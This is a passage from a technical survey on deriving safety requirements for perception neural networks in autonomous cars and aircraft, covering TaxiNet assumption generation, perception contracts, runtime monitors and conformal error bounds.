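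They also used an always-right network, but only after the search. They repeated the failed runs with the aircraft's true position and direction in place of the network's estimates, and every run met the requirement. None of these failures would have happened without the network's errors, although a more tolerant controller might also have prevented some of the failures.

Retraining on the same number of pictures, drawn from the Scenic program, raised the success rate to 82% and cut runway departures to 3.9%. Choosing the training scenes more evenly gave a success rate of 83% and a departure rate of 0.6%. The retrained network performed consistently throughout the day but still failed where the runways crossed.

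The 2017 method first worked out where the network's errors could matter, but this search did not. Vin and colleagues say that VerifAI and Scenic test the system as a single unit, and they built ScenicProver on top of Scenic to check the system in parts.

### Scoring errors by what they do to the driving

A full simulation takes a lot of computation, and developers often want to compare networks on recorded drives before they have a controller. Researchers have therefore proposed scores that weight each error by its likely effect on the car.

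An obstacle's distance alone is a poor guide to how much missing it matters. *Transcendental Idealism of Planner* (2023) considers a car travelling at 14 metres per second that needs about 30 metres to stop. The worst miss is at 30 metres, where braking could just have prevented the crash. The car would hit an obstacle 20 or 25 metres away even if it detected the obstacle. Two earlier scores nevertheless rate a miss as worse the closer the obstacle is.

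Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026), in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, score missed objects and false detections separately. For a missed object, the score is the hardest braking the car would have needed at any moment during the miss. If the object moves at a constant speed, the braking needed is:

a = v² / (2 × (R − v × t))

Here v is the speed at which the car approaches the object, R is the distance to it and t is the reaction time, set at 0.3 seconds. A car approaching a stationary vehicle at 20 metres per second must brake at 2.7 metres per second squared if the vehicle is 80 metres away. At 40 metres, it must brake at 5.9, which is above the 4.0 at which Kaul and colleagues begin to call an error critical.

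For a false detection, the score is the speed the car would lose by braking for something that isn't there. In one recording, a falsely detected object stayed about 20 metres ahead of the car for 19 seconds. It would never have required hard braking, but the car would have lost a total of 7.2 metres per second, or about 26 km/h.

The score can reverse a ranking based on the number of errors. On one collection of recorded drives, a detector called CenterPoint produced more false cars than a competing system, AB3DMOT (40,172 against 36,239). But AB3DMOT's false cars lasted longer and caused about 50% more total speed loss.

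Between 65% and 93% of all errors fell below the thresholds for critical errors. The rest were not necessarily dangerous, because the calculation ignores lanes. On one of the two datasets, about 90% of the missed cars rated critical were not in the test car's path. Kaul and colleagues recommend using the scores to find errors worth investigating, not to certify a car.

*Rethink 3D Object Detection from Physical World* (2025) likewise separates safe from unsafe errors and penalises a network for placing an object farther away than it is. This matches the stopping-distance example, where overestimating the distance made the car brake too late.

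Where an error happens also matters. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025) models a network with the same failure rate in different places. At high speed, failures reduced safety more on open roads than at intersections, but at low speed the reverse was true. A single acceptable error rate for the whole journey would not reflect this difference.

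Pham Cong and colleagues use a similar idea while the car is driving. Their software first examines a low-resolution picture and chooses an action. It then places an imaginary object at many points on the road and asks the controller whether the action would change:

sensitive places = all places where adding an object would change the action

The software examines only those places in high resolution, along with any detected objects that the current action depends on. It needs to check these objects because a false detection may already have triggered the hardest braking. Adding another object would then change nothing, so the software would find no sensitive places.

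On three datasets of driving images, the software chose the same action as a full high-resolution search in about 98% of cases, using about a quarter of the pixels. For the class of braking controllers described above, Pham Cong and colleagues prove that the actions always match if the detector works equally well on parts of an image and the examined parts cover every relevant object. Real images meet these conditions only approximately.

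The requirement compares the software's action with the high-resolution detector's, not with the true scene. If that detector misses a pedestrian, the software can match its action perfectly and the car will still fail to brake.

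## How can a network's requirement be computed from the system's?

In the invented braking example, the car crashed only when the network alternated between right and wrong answers. A requirement that guarantees safety therefore has to cover every sequence of answers the network might give. If the rest of the system has a finite number of states, a computer can work through all of them and calculate that requirement.

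### Splitting the system in two

Assume-guarantee reasoning starts by dividing the system into two parts. M₁ is the controller and the vehicle's dynamics (how it moves in response to commands), which engineers can model with some confidence. M₂ is the network and its camera. The camera belongs with the network because it can produce many different pictures from the same position, depending on the light, the weather and the state of the road, and nobody can model all of them.

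The notation ⟨A⟩ M ⟨Φ⟩ means that whenever M is part of a system that satisfies the assumption A, the system also satisfies the requirement Φ. The simplest rule is the two-step argument described earlier, with A as the condition on perception:

⟨A⟩ M₁ ⟨Φ⟩ and ⟨true⟩ M₂ ⟨A⟩ ⇒ ⟨true⟩ M₁ ‖ M₂ ⟨Φ⟩

The sign ‖ means that the two parts run together, and "true" stands for no assumption at all.

The difficulty is choosing A. If A requires every estimate to be exact, showing that the controller and vehicle are safe under A is easy, but no real network satisfies A. If A allows any estimate, every network satisfies it, but the vehicle may crash.

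Engineers used to look for A by trial and error. They checked a component against an environment that could do anything, studied the counterexample, added an assumption that ruled it out, and tried again. *Assumption Generation for Software Component Verification* (Giannakopoulou, Păsăreanu and Barringer, 2002) automated this search for ordinary software. Its tool reports that a component is safe in every environment, in none, or in exactly those that satisfy an assumption, which the tool prints.

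One example is a program that takes a lock before it changes a shared variable. The generated assumption requires every other program to hold the lock too before touching the variable. This can be compared to a game in which the component tries to reach an error and the environment tries to prevent it. The assumption contains all of the environment's winning strategies.

### The weakest assumption

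An assumption that contains all the winning strategies is the least demanding one that still guarantees safety. The weakest assumption A_w is defined by the condition that, for every possible component N:

N satisfies A_w ⇔ M₁ ‖ N satisfies Φ

The invented braking car, for example, must brake by its seventh picture, 40 metres from the stationary vehicle, to stop in time. If radar registers the vehicle throughout, the weakest assumption is that the network's first seven outputs include at least three detections in a row or at least four misses in a row. These are the two patterns that make the controller brake.

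The always-right and always-wrong networks both satisfy this condition, but the alternating one does not. The condition applies to a sequence of answers, so replacing it with any list of acceptable labels for single pictures would forbid some safe networks.

In a 2018 white paper on compositional verification, Păsăreanu and colleagues used contracts that described a network's behaviour on regions of similar inputs. For a car approaching traffic lights, they suggested that a network might be allowed to mistake green for yellow but never red for green. They chose such tolerances by judgement and had no general way to derive them from what the car must do. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) adapted the 2002 method to systems with a perception network. The adapted method calculates the tolerances without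 analysing the network.

### TaxiNet as a small set of states

The 2023 study uses TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing system in which a network estimates an aircraft's heading and its distance from the taxiway's centreline. Boeing's safety limits for taxiing require the aircraft to stay within 8 metres of the centreline and never point more than 35 degrees away from it.

The network has 24 layers and takes colour pictures of 360 by 200 pixels as input. *Closed-Loop Analysis of Vision-Based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023), a companion paper, reports that the network's estimates on 11,108 pictures were off by about 1.2 metres and 7.9 degrees on average. The network's outputs always lie within the safety limits, so they can never indicate that the aircraft has left the taxiway.

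Păsăreanu and colleagues divide position and heading into bands. A draft of their paper, *Assumption Generation for CPS with Machine Learning Components*, gives the boundaries of the coarsest version. The aircraft is "far left" or "far right" if it is more than 2.7 metres from the centreline, and otherwise in the "centre". It is "turned left" or "turned right" if it points more than about 11.7 degrees to that side, and otherwise "straight ahead". This gives nine combinations. The controller chooses its command from the network's estimate:

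| Estimated position | Turned left | Straight ahead | Turned right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Far left | Turn right | Turn right | Go straight |
| Centre | Turn right | Go straight | Turn left |
| Far right | Go straight | Turn left | Turn left |

In the model of the aircraft, a turn changes the heading by one band. If the aircraft then points to one side, it also moves one position to that side. An aircraft that turns left when it already points left breaks the 35-degree limit, and one that moves right when it is already far right leaves the taxiway.

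### From error states to an assumption

The algorithm has six steps:

1. Combine the controller and the aircraft into one transition system, a finite set of states with labelled steps between them. The network's estimate may take any value at every step, whatever the true state.
2. Mark every state that breaks a safety limit as an error, and hide the steps that perception does not take part in, such as the controller's commands.
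3. Work backwards from the errors. Once the network has given an estimate, the command and the movement follow automatically. If they lead to an error, the algorithm marks the estimate itself as the mistake.
4. Make the system deterministic, so that each sequence of visible steps leads to only one state. If the same sequence could end either safely or in an error, count it as an error.
5. Complete the system by adding a state for sequences that can never occur. The assumption places no restriction on what happens there.
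6. Delete the error state and every step that leads to it. The sequences that are left form the weakest assumption.

The third step differs from the 2002 version. The visible steps include reports of the aircraft's true state as well as the network's estimates. In ordinary software, the environment might avoid an error by not taking part in a step. A network cannot keep an aircraft on the taxiway by blocking a report of its true state, so the algorithm also works backwards through the true-state reports and restricts only the estimates.

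Before running the algorithm, Păsăreanu and colleagues checked the model with perfect estimates and found no errors. This test, like the one with the always-right network in the braking study, separates faults in the controller from faults in perception.

Within the model, the network and camera provably satisfy the weakest assumption exactly when the complete system is safe. A network that fails this check can therefore lead the modelled aircraft into an error. By contrast, a network could violate the "safeable" requirement for VerticalCAS without causing a collision.

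### One requirement by hand

Suppose that the aircraft is far right and turned right. It has three possible commands:

- If it goes straight, it moves one position further right and leaves the taxiway.
- If it turns right, it exceeds 35 degrees.
- If it turns left, it ends up far right but pointing straight ahead, which is within both limits.

Only a left turn is safe. According to the controller's table, three estimates produce one, so the requirement on the network is:

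true state is (far right, turned right) ⇒ estimate is (far right, turned right), (far right, straight ahead) or (centre, turned right)

Two of these estimates are wrong, but both make the aircraft move as it would with a perfect network. For example, the aircraft may be 5 metres to the right and point 20 degrees to the right. If the network reports the correct heading but an offset of 1 metre, placing the aircraft in the centre, the controller turns left. It also turns left if the network reports the correct offset but a heading of zero.

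Now suppose the network outputs 2 metres and 10 degrees. These values fall in the "centre" and "straight ahead" bands, so the controller goes straight and the modelled aircraft leaves the taxiway. This estimate is wrong by 3 metres and 10 degrees, whereas the harmless estimates were wrong by 4 metres or by 20 degrees. A tester who ranked errors by size could easily misjudge which is the most dangerous.

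Păsăreanu and colleagues call these conditions local specifications, and a second algorithm extracts them from the error steps. Testers can check them one picture at a time, as long as they know the aircraft's true position in each picture. Boeing has used them to help work out the network's requirements.

The same reasoning covers the other true states. The aircraft can reach only seven of the nine, because it cannot arrive at the far left while turned right, or at the far right while turned left. For one network, the paper prints error rates measured on the 11,108 pictures. They make it possible to compare how often an estimate falls in exactly the right bands with how often it is good enough:

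| True state | Safe commands | Estimate exactly right | Estimate acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centre, straight ahead | Any | 65% | 100% |
| Centre, turned left | Straight or right | 92% | 99.8% |
| Centre, turned right | Straight or left | 50% | 90% |
| Far left, straight ahead | Straight or right | 22% | 99% |
| Far right, straight ahead | Straight or left | 41% | 88% |
| Far left, turned left | Right | 31% | 97% |
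| Far right, turned right | Left | 31% | 74% |

These percentages treat errors in position and heading as independent, as the paper's model does. The network is least often exactly right when the aircraft is far left and heading straight ahead, but almost all its errors there are harmless, so improving its accuracy in that state would do little for safety. The state in the last row needs urgent attention.

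### Why local requirements ask for too much

A network that meets all the local requirements also satisfies the weakest assumption, so the system is safe. But a network can satisfy the weakest assumption without meeting all the local requirements. For example, suppose a network is always right when the aircraft is in the centre and straight ahead, and always wrong elsewhere. In the model, the aircraft starts in that state and the controller steers straight, so the aircraft never leaves it. The system is safe and the network satisfies the weakest assumption, even though it violates the local requirements for all the other states.

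Engineers would probably want to reject this network anyway, because a real aircraft will eventually leave the centre. The stricter local requirements give some protection against such differences between the model and the world.

The opposite problem arises in the centre, where the local requirement permits any estimate. The network in the table often mistakes "straight ahead" for "turned left" there, so the controller turns right in 29% of cases. The turn is safe at that moment, but it takes the aircraft into the state where the network most often makes dangerous errors. The weakest assumption excludes only what would make a crash unavoidable or possible within the model, and includes no preference for staying away from the edge. If engineers also want the aircraft to follow the centreline closely, they have to add that to the system's requirement before running the algorithm.

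### Using the assumption as a monitor

The rule still requires showing that perception satisfies assumption A. Păsăreanu and colleagues consider a formal proof infeasible, because it would have to cover a large network, the camera and every condition in which the aircraft might taxi. They propose instead to enforce A with a run-time monitor, which checks each estimate before the controller acts on it and stops autonomous operation if the estimate would violate A.

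During taxiing, the monitor has no access to the aircraft's true state, because the network is there to estimate it. Păsăreanu and colleagues therefore generate a version of the assumption that mentions only estimates. This version is generally stricter, because it has to forbid every estimate that would be unsafe in at least one of the states the aircraft might be in.

Sometimes no such assumption exists. Suppose the aircraft may start either far right and turned right, or far left and turned left. The only safe command is a left turn in the first case and a right turn in the second. No estimate is safe in both, so a monitor without other information would have to stop the aircraft at once.

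The published monitor avoids this because the model always starts with the aircraft in the centre, pointing straight ahead. Each command has exactly one result, so the monitor can compute the true state from the commands. This is a form of dead reckoning, in which a navigator calculates a position from a known starting point and the movements since then. The monitor has seven states, one for each true state the aircraft can reach.

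The monitor therefore uses the estimates only to predict the controller's command, and does not compare them with the aircraft's actual position and heading. A network that always output "far left, turned right" would pass, because the controller would always go straight. If a gust of wind pushed the real aircraft to the right, the monitor would still compute its position as the centre, where any estimate is acceptable. The monitor's guarantee depends on a known starting state and an exact model of every movement.

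### How often would the monitor intervene?

Păsăreanu and colleagues used PRISM, a tool that calculates probabilities in models of this kind, to confirm that the monitored system never breaks the two limits. They then calculated the probability that the monitor intervenes with each of two networks, one more accurate than the other. For both, the probability approaches 1 as the run gets longer, but it rises much more slowly for the more accurate network.

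The error rates in the table above give figures for one of the two. The monitor cannot intervene at the first estimate, because every estimate is acceptable in the starting state. With a probability of 29%, the aircraft then turns right, and in its new state the next estimate is unacceptable 26% of the time:

0.294 × 0.257 = 0.076, or 7.6%

A rarer path, through a mistaken left turn, adds 0.1 percentage points. Continuing the calculation gives a 27% probability that the monitor has intervened by the fifth estimate and a 49% probability by the tenth. An aircraft that stopped this often would be safe but not very useful as an autonomous vehicle. Păsăreanu acknowledges in the talk *Compositional Verification and Runtime Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* that such a monitor prevents the system from operating.

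These figures also assume that the network's errors are independent from one picture to the next, but a skid mark or low sun can cause errors in several pictures in a row. The figures also average over all the conditions in the data, whereas Watson and colleagues build a separate error model for each condition.

### Size and running time

Păsăreanu and colleagues repeated the calculation with narrower position bands, using a MacBook Air. These are some of the results:

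| Positions across the taxiway | States in the controller and aircraft model | States in the assumption | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 99 | 7 | 0.08 seconds |
| 31 | 8,919 | 91 | 0.4 seconds |
| 51 | 23,859 | 151 | 2.9 seconds |
| 101 | 92,709 | 301 | 81.5 seconds |

With 101 positions and three headings, the network has 303 possible outputs. The model tracks both the true state and the estimate, which makes 303 × 303 = 91,809 combinations. The assumption grows much more slowly because it needs only one state for each true state the aircraft can reach. A monitor with 301 states could run on almost any computer, and a person could inspect it.

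These figures depend on how many quantities the network estimates, not on the network's size, because the method does not analyze the network's internals. If TaxiNet also had to estimate the aircraft's speed in ten bands, the number of pairs of true and estimated states would rise a hundredfold, to about 9 million. A network for a car in traffic would also have to estimate the positions and speeds of the surrounding vehicles. Păsăreanu and colleagues suggest grouping outputs that lead to the same decision, or building the assumption gradually, but they tested neither on a larger system.

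### What the discrete model leaves out

The theorem applies to the modelled aircraft, and the model's bands can hide dangerous differences. An aircraft 3 metres right of the centreline and one 7.9 metres to the right are both "far right". If the second is taxiing at 5 metres per second and pointing 30 degrees to the right, it is moving sideways at 2.5 metres per second and will cross the 8-metre limit in 0.04 seconds. In the model, a left turn is safe in this state, but a real aircraft would cross the limit whatever the network estimated.

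Narrower position bands reduce this problem but do not remove it, because Păsăreanu and colleagues kept the same three headings in every version. An aircraft pointing 11 degrees to the right still counts as "straight ahead", and in the model it can go straight indefinitely without leaving its position band. At 5 metres per second, a real aircraft would drift almost a metre to the right every second and cross the whole 5.4-metre centre band in less than six seconds.

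A sound model would have to include every position the real aircraft could reach from each band, as Julian and Kochenderfer's forward analysis of HorizontalCAS does. Each command could then lead to several next states, so the assumption would become stricter and the monitor could no longer track the true state just by counting commands.

The model also omits braking distance. When the monitor rejects an estimate, the modelled aircraft stays where it is, within its limits. A real aircraft would keep rolling while it braked or while a pilot took over. If it were already near the edge, the monitor would have to intervene earlier, and the engineers would have to model the stopping manoeuvre to find out how much earlier.

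Writing the assumption down at least lets others criticize these gaps. Li and colleagues found that papers often leave their assumptions about perception vague, but the TaxiNet assumption is explicit enough that an engineer can go through its seven states and ask what happens in each if the wind blows.

### Work since 2023

Several later methods address the unknown true state by working with a set of possible states. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* uses perception contracts in reverse, going from an estimate to all the true states that could have produced it. In *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues, 2025), the network outputs a set of states that contains the true one with a chosen probability, such as 95%. A "shield" then permits only commands that are safe in every state in the set.

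In the nine-state model, a set containing "far right, turned right" and "far right, straight ahead" would still permit a left turn. If it also contained "far left, turned left", no command would be safe in all three states. Scarbro and colleagues call this being stuck and do not say what the aircraft should do next.

They tested the idea on a simulated wheeled robot that stood in for an aircraft, with 15 possible states. Unlike the 2023 model, theirs includes a small chance that the robot veers left or right when told to go straight. Raising the required probability from 95% to 99% or 99.5% made the sets larger, so the robot left the taxiway less often but got stuck more often. Compared with a shield that relied on the network's single best estimate, theirs made the robot more likely to complete its run at 95% but less likely at the higher settings.

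Their proof for a complete run covers only perfect perception, and assumes that the robot starts safely and never gets stuck. If the shield allows each command a risk of at most λ, the probability of failure within n steps is at most:

1 − (1 − λ)ⁿ

With λ = 0.1, the strictest setting tested, and 30 steps, the limit is 96%, which rules out very little. The paper leaves such a guarantee for imperfect perception to future work. One obstacle is that the shield changes where the robot goes, and therefore which pictures its camera takes, so the data used to set the 95% may no longer be representative. *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2026) addresses the same problem.

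*GUARDIAN* (2026) filters steering commands in a similar way when somebody has tampered with the network's input. In a simulated taxiing run, the tampering made an unprotected aircraft break its safety limits, but an aircraft with the filter stayed on the runway. Each step took about 0.03 seconds to calculate, which is fast enough to use while taxiing.

Other researchers have dropped the bands. *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2025) models the system's motion continuously and looks for the worst sequence of perception errors within a given range. Engineers have to supply that range, so the method checks a proposed requirement on the network but does not produce one. To replace the 2023 algorithm with this method, they would have to try different ranges until they found the widest safe one. *Stochastic World Models for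 Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) uses learned models of the world to verify systems that include a small version of TaxiNet.

*Recomposition* (2024) also brings the original idea back to ordinary software, reusing two steps of the 2002 algorithm to verify systems written in TLA+, a language for describing software designs.

Păsăreanu and colleagues suggested, but did not test, that local requirements could make training easier because a network would not have to learn distinctions that don't affect the aircraft. *Incorporating System-level Safety Requirements in Perception Models via Reinforcement Learning* (2024) trains perception networks for a simulated car with the system's safety rules as part of the reward, and reports that the car became safer. This method uses the system's requirement directly in training, without first calculating a requirement for the network,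 so a tester who receives the finished network has no list of acceptable estimates to check it against.

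## How are requirements set when a network's errors vary with conditions?

Engineers can calculate TaxiNet's weakest assumption from the controller and the aircraft without running the network, but they cannot determine from this calculation whether the real network can meet the assumption, or in what light. A network's errors may be small at noon and large at dusk, so several research groups use measured errors to set requirements.

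### The two conditions of a perception contract

A perception contract M gives a set M(x) of allowed network outputs for each true state x. *Refining Perception Contracts* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023) defines it by two conditions. The network's output in state x and environment e is written h(x, e), where e describes factors such as light and weather.

- **Conformance:** h(x, e) lies in M(x) for every state and environment that the contract covers.
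- **Correctness:** the system meets its requirement as long as every output lies in M(x), whichever member of the set it is.

If both conditions hold and the contract covers every state the system can reach, the real system meets its requirement in those environments. Larger sets make conformance easier but correctness harder.

Here is a small lane-keeping example. A car must keep its centre within 0.8 metres of the middle of the lane. The network estimates the car's offset y from the middle, with positive numbers to the right. At each step, the controller moves the car sideways by half the estimate ŷ:

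new offset = y − ŷ / 2

The new offset has to lie between −0.8 and 0.8, so the allowed estimates are:

M(y) = everything from 2y − 1.6 to 2y + 1.6

| True offset | Allowed estimates |
|---|---|
| 0 m | −1.6 to 1.6 m |
| 0.4 m | −0.8 to 2.4 m |
| 0.8 m | 0 to 3.2 m |

When the car is in the middle of the lane, the network's estimate of its offset is allowed to be wrong by up to 1.6 metres in either direction. At the right-hand limit, the network is allowed to overestimate the offset by up to 2.4 metres but underestimate it by only 0.8 metres, because a negative estimate would steer the car further right.

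Suppose the network's error never exceeds 0.5 metres in sunshine. At the right-hand limit, its estimates lie between 0.3 and 1.3 metres, all of which M allows. In heavy rain, the error can reach 1 metre, so the network may return −0.2 metres at the limit, and the car then moves to 0.9 metres and leaves its lane. The network meets the contract in sunshine but not in rain, so the engineers have to improve the network, change the controller or keep the car off the road when it rains.

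A narrower contract could allow only estimates within 0.5 metres of the truth. The network still conforms to this contract in sunshine, and the contract supports the stronger conclusion that the car is never more than 0.65 metres from the middle after the first step. However, a network with errors of 0.6 metres in light rain would violate it but satisfy the wider contract.

Hsieh, Misailovic and colleagues (2021), in *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception*, developed an early version of this idea for a car whose controller uses two estimates, the offset d and the angle ψ (psi) between the car and the lane:

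steering angle = ψ + arctan(K × d / v)

Here v is the car's speed and K sets how sharply the controller corrects an offset. The controller steers by this sum alone, up to a maximum angle, so errors in the two estimates can cancel. With K = 2 and a speed of 10 metres per second, reporting an offset of 0.5 metres for a centred car adds 5.7 degrees of steering, and underestimating ψ by 5.7 degrees cancels it. A requirement that limited each error separately would forbid some harmless combinations.

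### Building a contract from data

Hsieh and colleagues take the centre of each set of allowed outputs from data and its size from the safety requirement. They run the network on simulated images and fit straight lines that give its typical output for each true value. They then use the controller's program code to calculate the largest set around that output that keeps the vehicle safe. A program-analysis tool confirms that the vehicle is safe for every output in the set. The method assumes that the vehicle would be safe with perfect perception.

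The contract is therefore correct by design, but the network's real outputs may not all fall inside it. Hsieh and colleagues measured how many did for a simulated electric car and a farm robot that drives between rows of maize. In some conditions more than 90% of outputs fell inside, but in parts of the state space the match was poor. They attribute the poor match to a strict version of the requirement, which had to hold from each step to the next.

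Li and colleagues work in the opposite order, taking both the centre and the size from data and checking safety afterwards. Their main example is a system that guides an aircraft from 2,300 metres away down a 3-degree slope to the runway, using camera pictures to estimate its position. The method has five steps:

1. Choose many states and environments at random and record the network's output in each.
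2. Fit a curve that gives the typical output for each true state.
3. Around that curve, fit a margin wide enough to contain a chosen share of the outputs.
4. Check whether the aircraft lands safely for every output within the margin.
5. If the check fails, narrow the range of states and environments and start again, until the proof succeeds or a real failure turns up.

The result is a contract and a list of conditions in which it supports safe landing. The method also found counterexamples for the landing system and identified a low sun as a condition that could make the landing unsafe. A second study, of a drone flying through a series of gates, also produced a set of safe conditions.

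The fifth step fits the requirement to the network as well as the network to the requirement. If the network performs badly in low sun, the method excludes low sun instead of requiring a better network. Developers could misuse this freedom, as they could when Bennaceur and colleagues excluded extreme fog from a car's operating conditions. But the published result lists the excluded conditions, so an airline can see when it must not use the system, and a regulator can decide whether the system is useful in the remaining conditions.

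### Which condition do engineers prove?

Engineers can prove correctness because it concerns the controller and the vehicle, which they can describe in equations. Conformance concerns a large network, a camera and the weather, which are harder to describe this way, so both groups estimate it from samples. Li and colleagues calculate a guaranteed minimum from the measured share, using the same formula that AutoSpec uses for its rules. A margin of one percentage point at 99.9% confidence requires about 34,500 samples. The objection to AutoSpec applies here too, because the algorithm fits the contract to the same samples it later uses to judge the contract. Engineers could avoid this by measuring conformance on fresh samples.

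Even a sound estimate covers single outputs, whereas the safety proof needs every output in a run to conform. Suppose that 99% of outputs conform and that violations occur independently. The chance that all the outputs in a run of 100 steps conform is:

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

The proof then covers only 37% of runs. Many outputs outside the contract are harmless, so not all of the other 63% end in a crash, but the contract gives no information about those runs. For the proof to cover 99% of runs, about 99.99% of individual outputs would have to conform to it.

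Engineers can also monitor an assumption during use. Cheng, Huang and colleagues did this in *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks* for an Audi network that turns camera images into the next point the car should drive to. They wanted to prove that the network never suggests steering far left when the road bends right. To avoid defining "bends right" in pixels, they trained a small second network to recognise such bends from the values of neurons near the Audi network's output.

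They then recorded the range of those neurons' values over the training images and proved the property for all values within those ranges. If a neuron's value stayed between −0.1 and 0.6 in training but reaches 0.8 on the road, a monitor warns that the proof no longer applies. The method could not prove the stronger property that the network never suggests driving straight ahead on a right-hand bend. The proof also does not cover bends that the second network fails to recognise, and the monitor would not report these mistakes. For some conditions, such as traffic in the next lane, the second network did barely better than chance.

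### Correcting the estimate while driving

A moving car does not know its true state, so it cannot look up M(x). *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* therefore uses the contract in reverse:

M⁻¹(ŷ) = all states y for which ŷ is in M(y)

The controller then acts as if the car were in the riskiest of these states. In the lane-keeping example, the narrower contract allows errors of up to 0.5 metres. If the network returns 0.3 metres, the true offset lies between −0.2 and 0.8. The riskiest possibility is 0.8, so the controller moves the car 0.4 metres to the left. If the true offset was −0.2, the car ends up at −0.6, still in its lane but further from the middle than before.

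The study tested the method in the driving simulator CARLA, on a car that has to stay in its lane and keep its distance from the vehicle ahead. One network finds the vehicle ahead and another finds the lane markings. The study combined three roads, six kinds of weather and three steering controllers into 54 scenarios. The car was safe in all 54 with perfect perception, but with the networks it was safe only in the nine with clear skies. In the other 45, which had rain and fog, it hit the vehicle ahead or left its lane.

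The correction made 33 of those 45 scenarios safe, or 73%. In the scenarios it rescued, the car took 2.8% longer on average than it would have with perfect perception, so it did not achieve safety by crawling or stopping. The numbers below are scenarios rescued out of three, one for each road:

| Weather | Pure Pursuit controller | Stanley controller | Simple geometric controller |
|---|---|---|---|
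| 1 (most fog and rain) | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| 4 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 5 (least fog and rain) | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The researchers traced all 12 failures to non-conformance, meaning that the car's true state was missing from the set of possible states. They had trained another network to produce this set, using about 5,000 pairs of true states and outputs from three hours of simulated driving, rather than calculating it from a proven contract. In scenarios outside the training data, the set contained the true state 91.2% of the time.

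The controller evidently matters too. With the same perception networks, the correction rescued all 15 bad-weather scenarios when the car used the simple geometric controller but only six of 15 when it used Pure Pursuit. One possible reason is that Pure Pursuit took the car into positions where the set was more often wrong.

Acting on the riskiest state also requires a suitable definition of risk. For the distance to the vehicle ahead, braking for the nearest possible position is safe for all the others. Lane position is harder because the car can leave on either side. Suppose errors reach 0.75 metres and the network returns 0.05, so the true offset lies between −0.7 and 0.8. If risk is the distance from the middle, the controller steers as if the offset were 0.8 and moves the car 0.4 metres left. A car that was at −0.7 ends up at −1.1, outside its lane, whereas steering by the original estimate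 would have kept it inside. The method's safety proof assumes that this cannot happen, and the researchers chose the weights in their risk measure by trial and error to meet that assumption.

### Replacing the network with its error rates

A contract gives a yes-or-no answer, and Watson and colleagues point out that it cannot tell engineers how safe a system is if the network sometimes violates it. They instead replace the network with a table of measured error rates. For each true state s and environment e, the table gives the probability of each output y:

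probability of y = (test pictures from s and e with output y) / (all test pictures from s and e)

The controller and vehicle determine what happens after each output. Together with the table, they form a Markov chain, a model in which the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state. A standard tool can then calculate the chance that the system fails within a given number of steps.

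Watson and colleagues applied this to TaxiNet, separating Boeing's pictures into bright and dark. The network put the aircraft's heading in the right band in 91.25% of bright pictures but only 53.87% of dark ones. In dark pictures where the aircraft was centred and pointing straight ahead, the network returned the correct state 499 times and wrongly reported a turn to one side 621 times.

They then modelled taxiing in stretches of 20 steps, each either bright or dark. The aircraft had at least a 90% chance of starting centred and straight. These are the highest probabilities that it breaks its position or heading limits within two stretches:

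| First stretch | Second stretch | Probability of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Bright | Bright | 3.0% |
| Bright | Dark | 32.3% |
| Dark | Bright | 36.8% |
| Dark | Dark | 55.1% |
| Pooled pictures | Pooled pictures | 30.7% |

The last row uses one table of error rates for all the pictures. Its figure is ten times too high for a bright day and little more than half the true figure for darkness. Darkness followed by light is worse than light followed by darkness, probably because errors in the dark leave the aircraft near the edge with another 20 steps in which to go over it.

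Engineers can also set the highest failure probability they will accept and calculate which starting states meet that limit. With a limit of 1%, the aircraft may taxi for two bright stretches from some starting states, such as centred and straight. In the dark, the failure probability is at least 26.5% from every starting state, even for a single stretch. The calculation turns the system's requirement into a rule about when pilots may use the network. To find a requirement on the network itself, engineers could change the error rates in the table until the dark stretches met the limit.

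Errors can also vary with conditions other than weather, such as the direction of a turn. In a second study, a model racing car used a laser scanner and a network to find its position on a track. If the car had at least a 90% probability of starting centred and straight, its probability of failing was at most 6.9% on a loop of four right turns and at most 33.8% on a loop of four left turns.

If nobody knows the order in which conditions will occur, Watson and colleagues use a bound that holds for any order. Suppose that the probabilities of the possible starting states satisfy some condition φ. If every kind of stretch then has at most a probability ε of failure, and the aircraft again satisfies φ at the end of each stretch that it completes, k stretches have at most this probability of failure:

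1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ

If every stretch is bright, ε can be 0.01, which gives a bound of 9.6% for ten stretches. For any mixture of bright and dark, Watson and colleagues proved the bound with ε = 0.306, and it reaches 67% after three stretches. The true probability may be much lower, because the bound assumes the worst case at every stretch. They also warn against taking the exact figures too seriously, since the aircraft model is coarse.

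The error table must fully describe the network's behavior within each condition. Like the earlier calculations for TaxiNet's monitor, the model treats successive errors as independent, in this case given the state and the lighting. It also includes only two lighting conditions, so it gives no figure for dusk.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction is a way to get an error bound from past data without assuming anything about the shape of the error distribution. Suppose engineers record the largest perception error in each of 99 drives and sort these errors from smallest to largest. If the next drive is no different in kind from the others, its largest error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so there is a 95% chance that it is no larger than the 95th error on the original list.

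Exchangeability is the condition that the next drive is no different in kind from the others. It means that reordering all 100 drives would not change their probabilities. Engineers use whole drives because errors within one drive are usually related. A car that estimates its position wrongly in fog will probably do so again a tenth of a second later.

A single bound on the network's error for the whole drive can be far too cautious. If the network is accurate on straight roads and poor at corners, the errors at corners determine the bound everywhere. In *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*, Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025) instead divide the possible states into regions and calculate a bound for each, using the largest error in that region from each recorded run.

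Each region has its own probability of exceeding its bound, and the probabilities may add up to no more than the total that the engineers accept:

α₁ + α₂ + … + α_M = α

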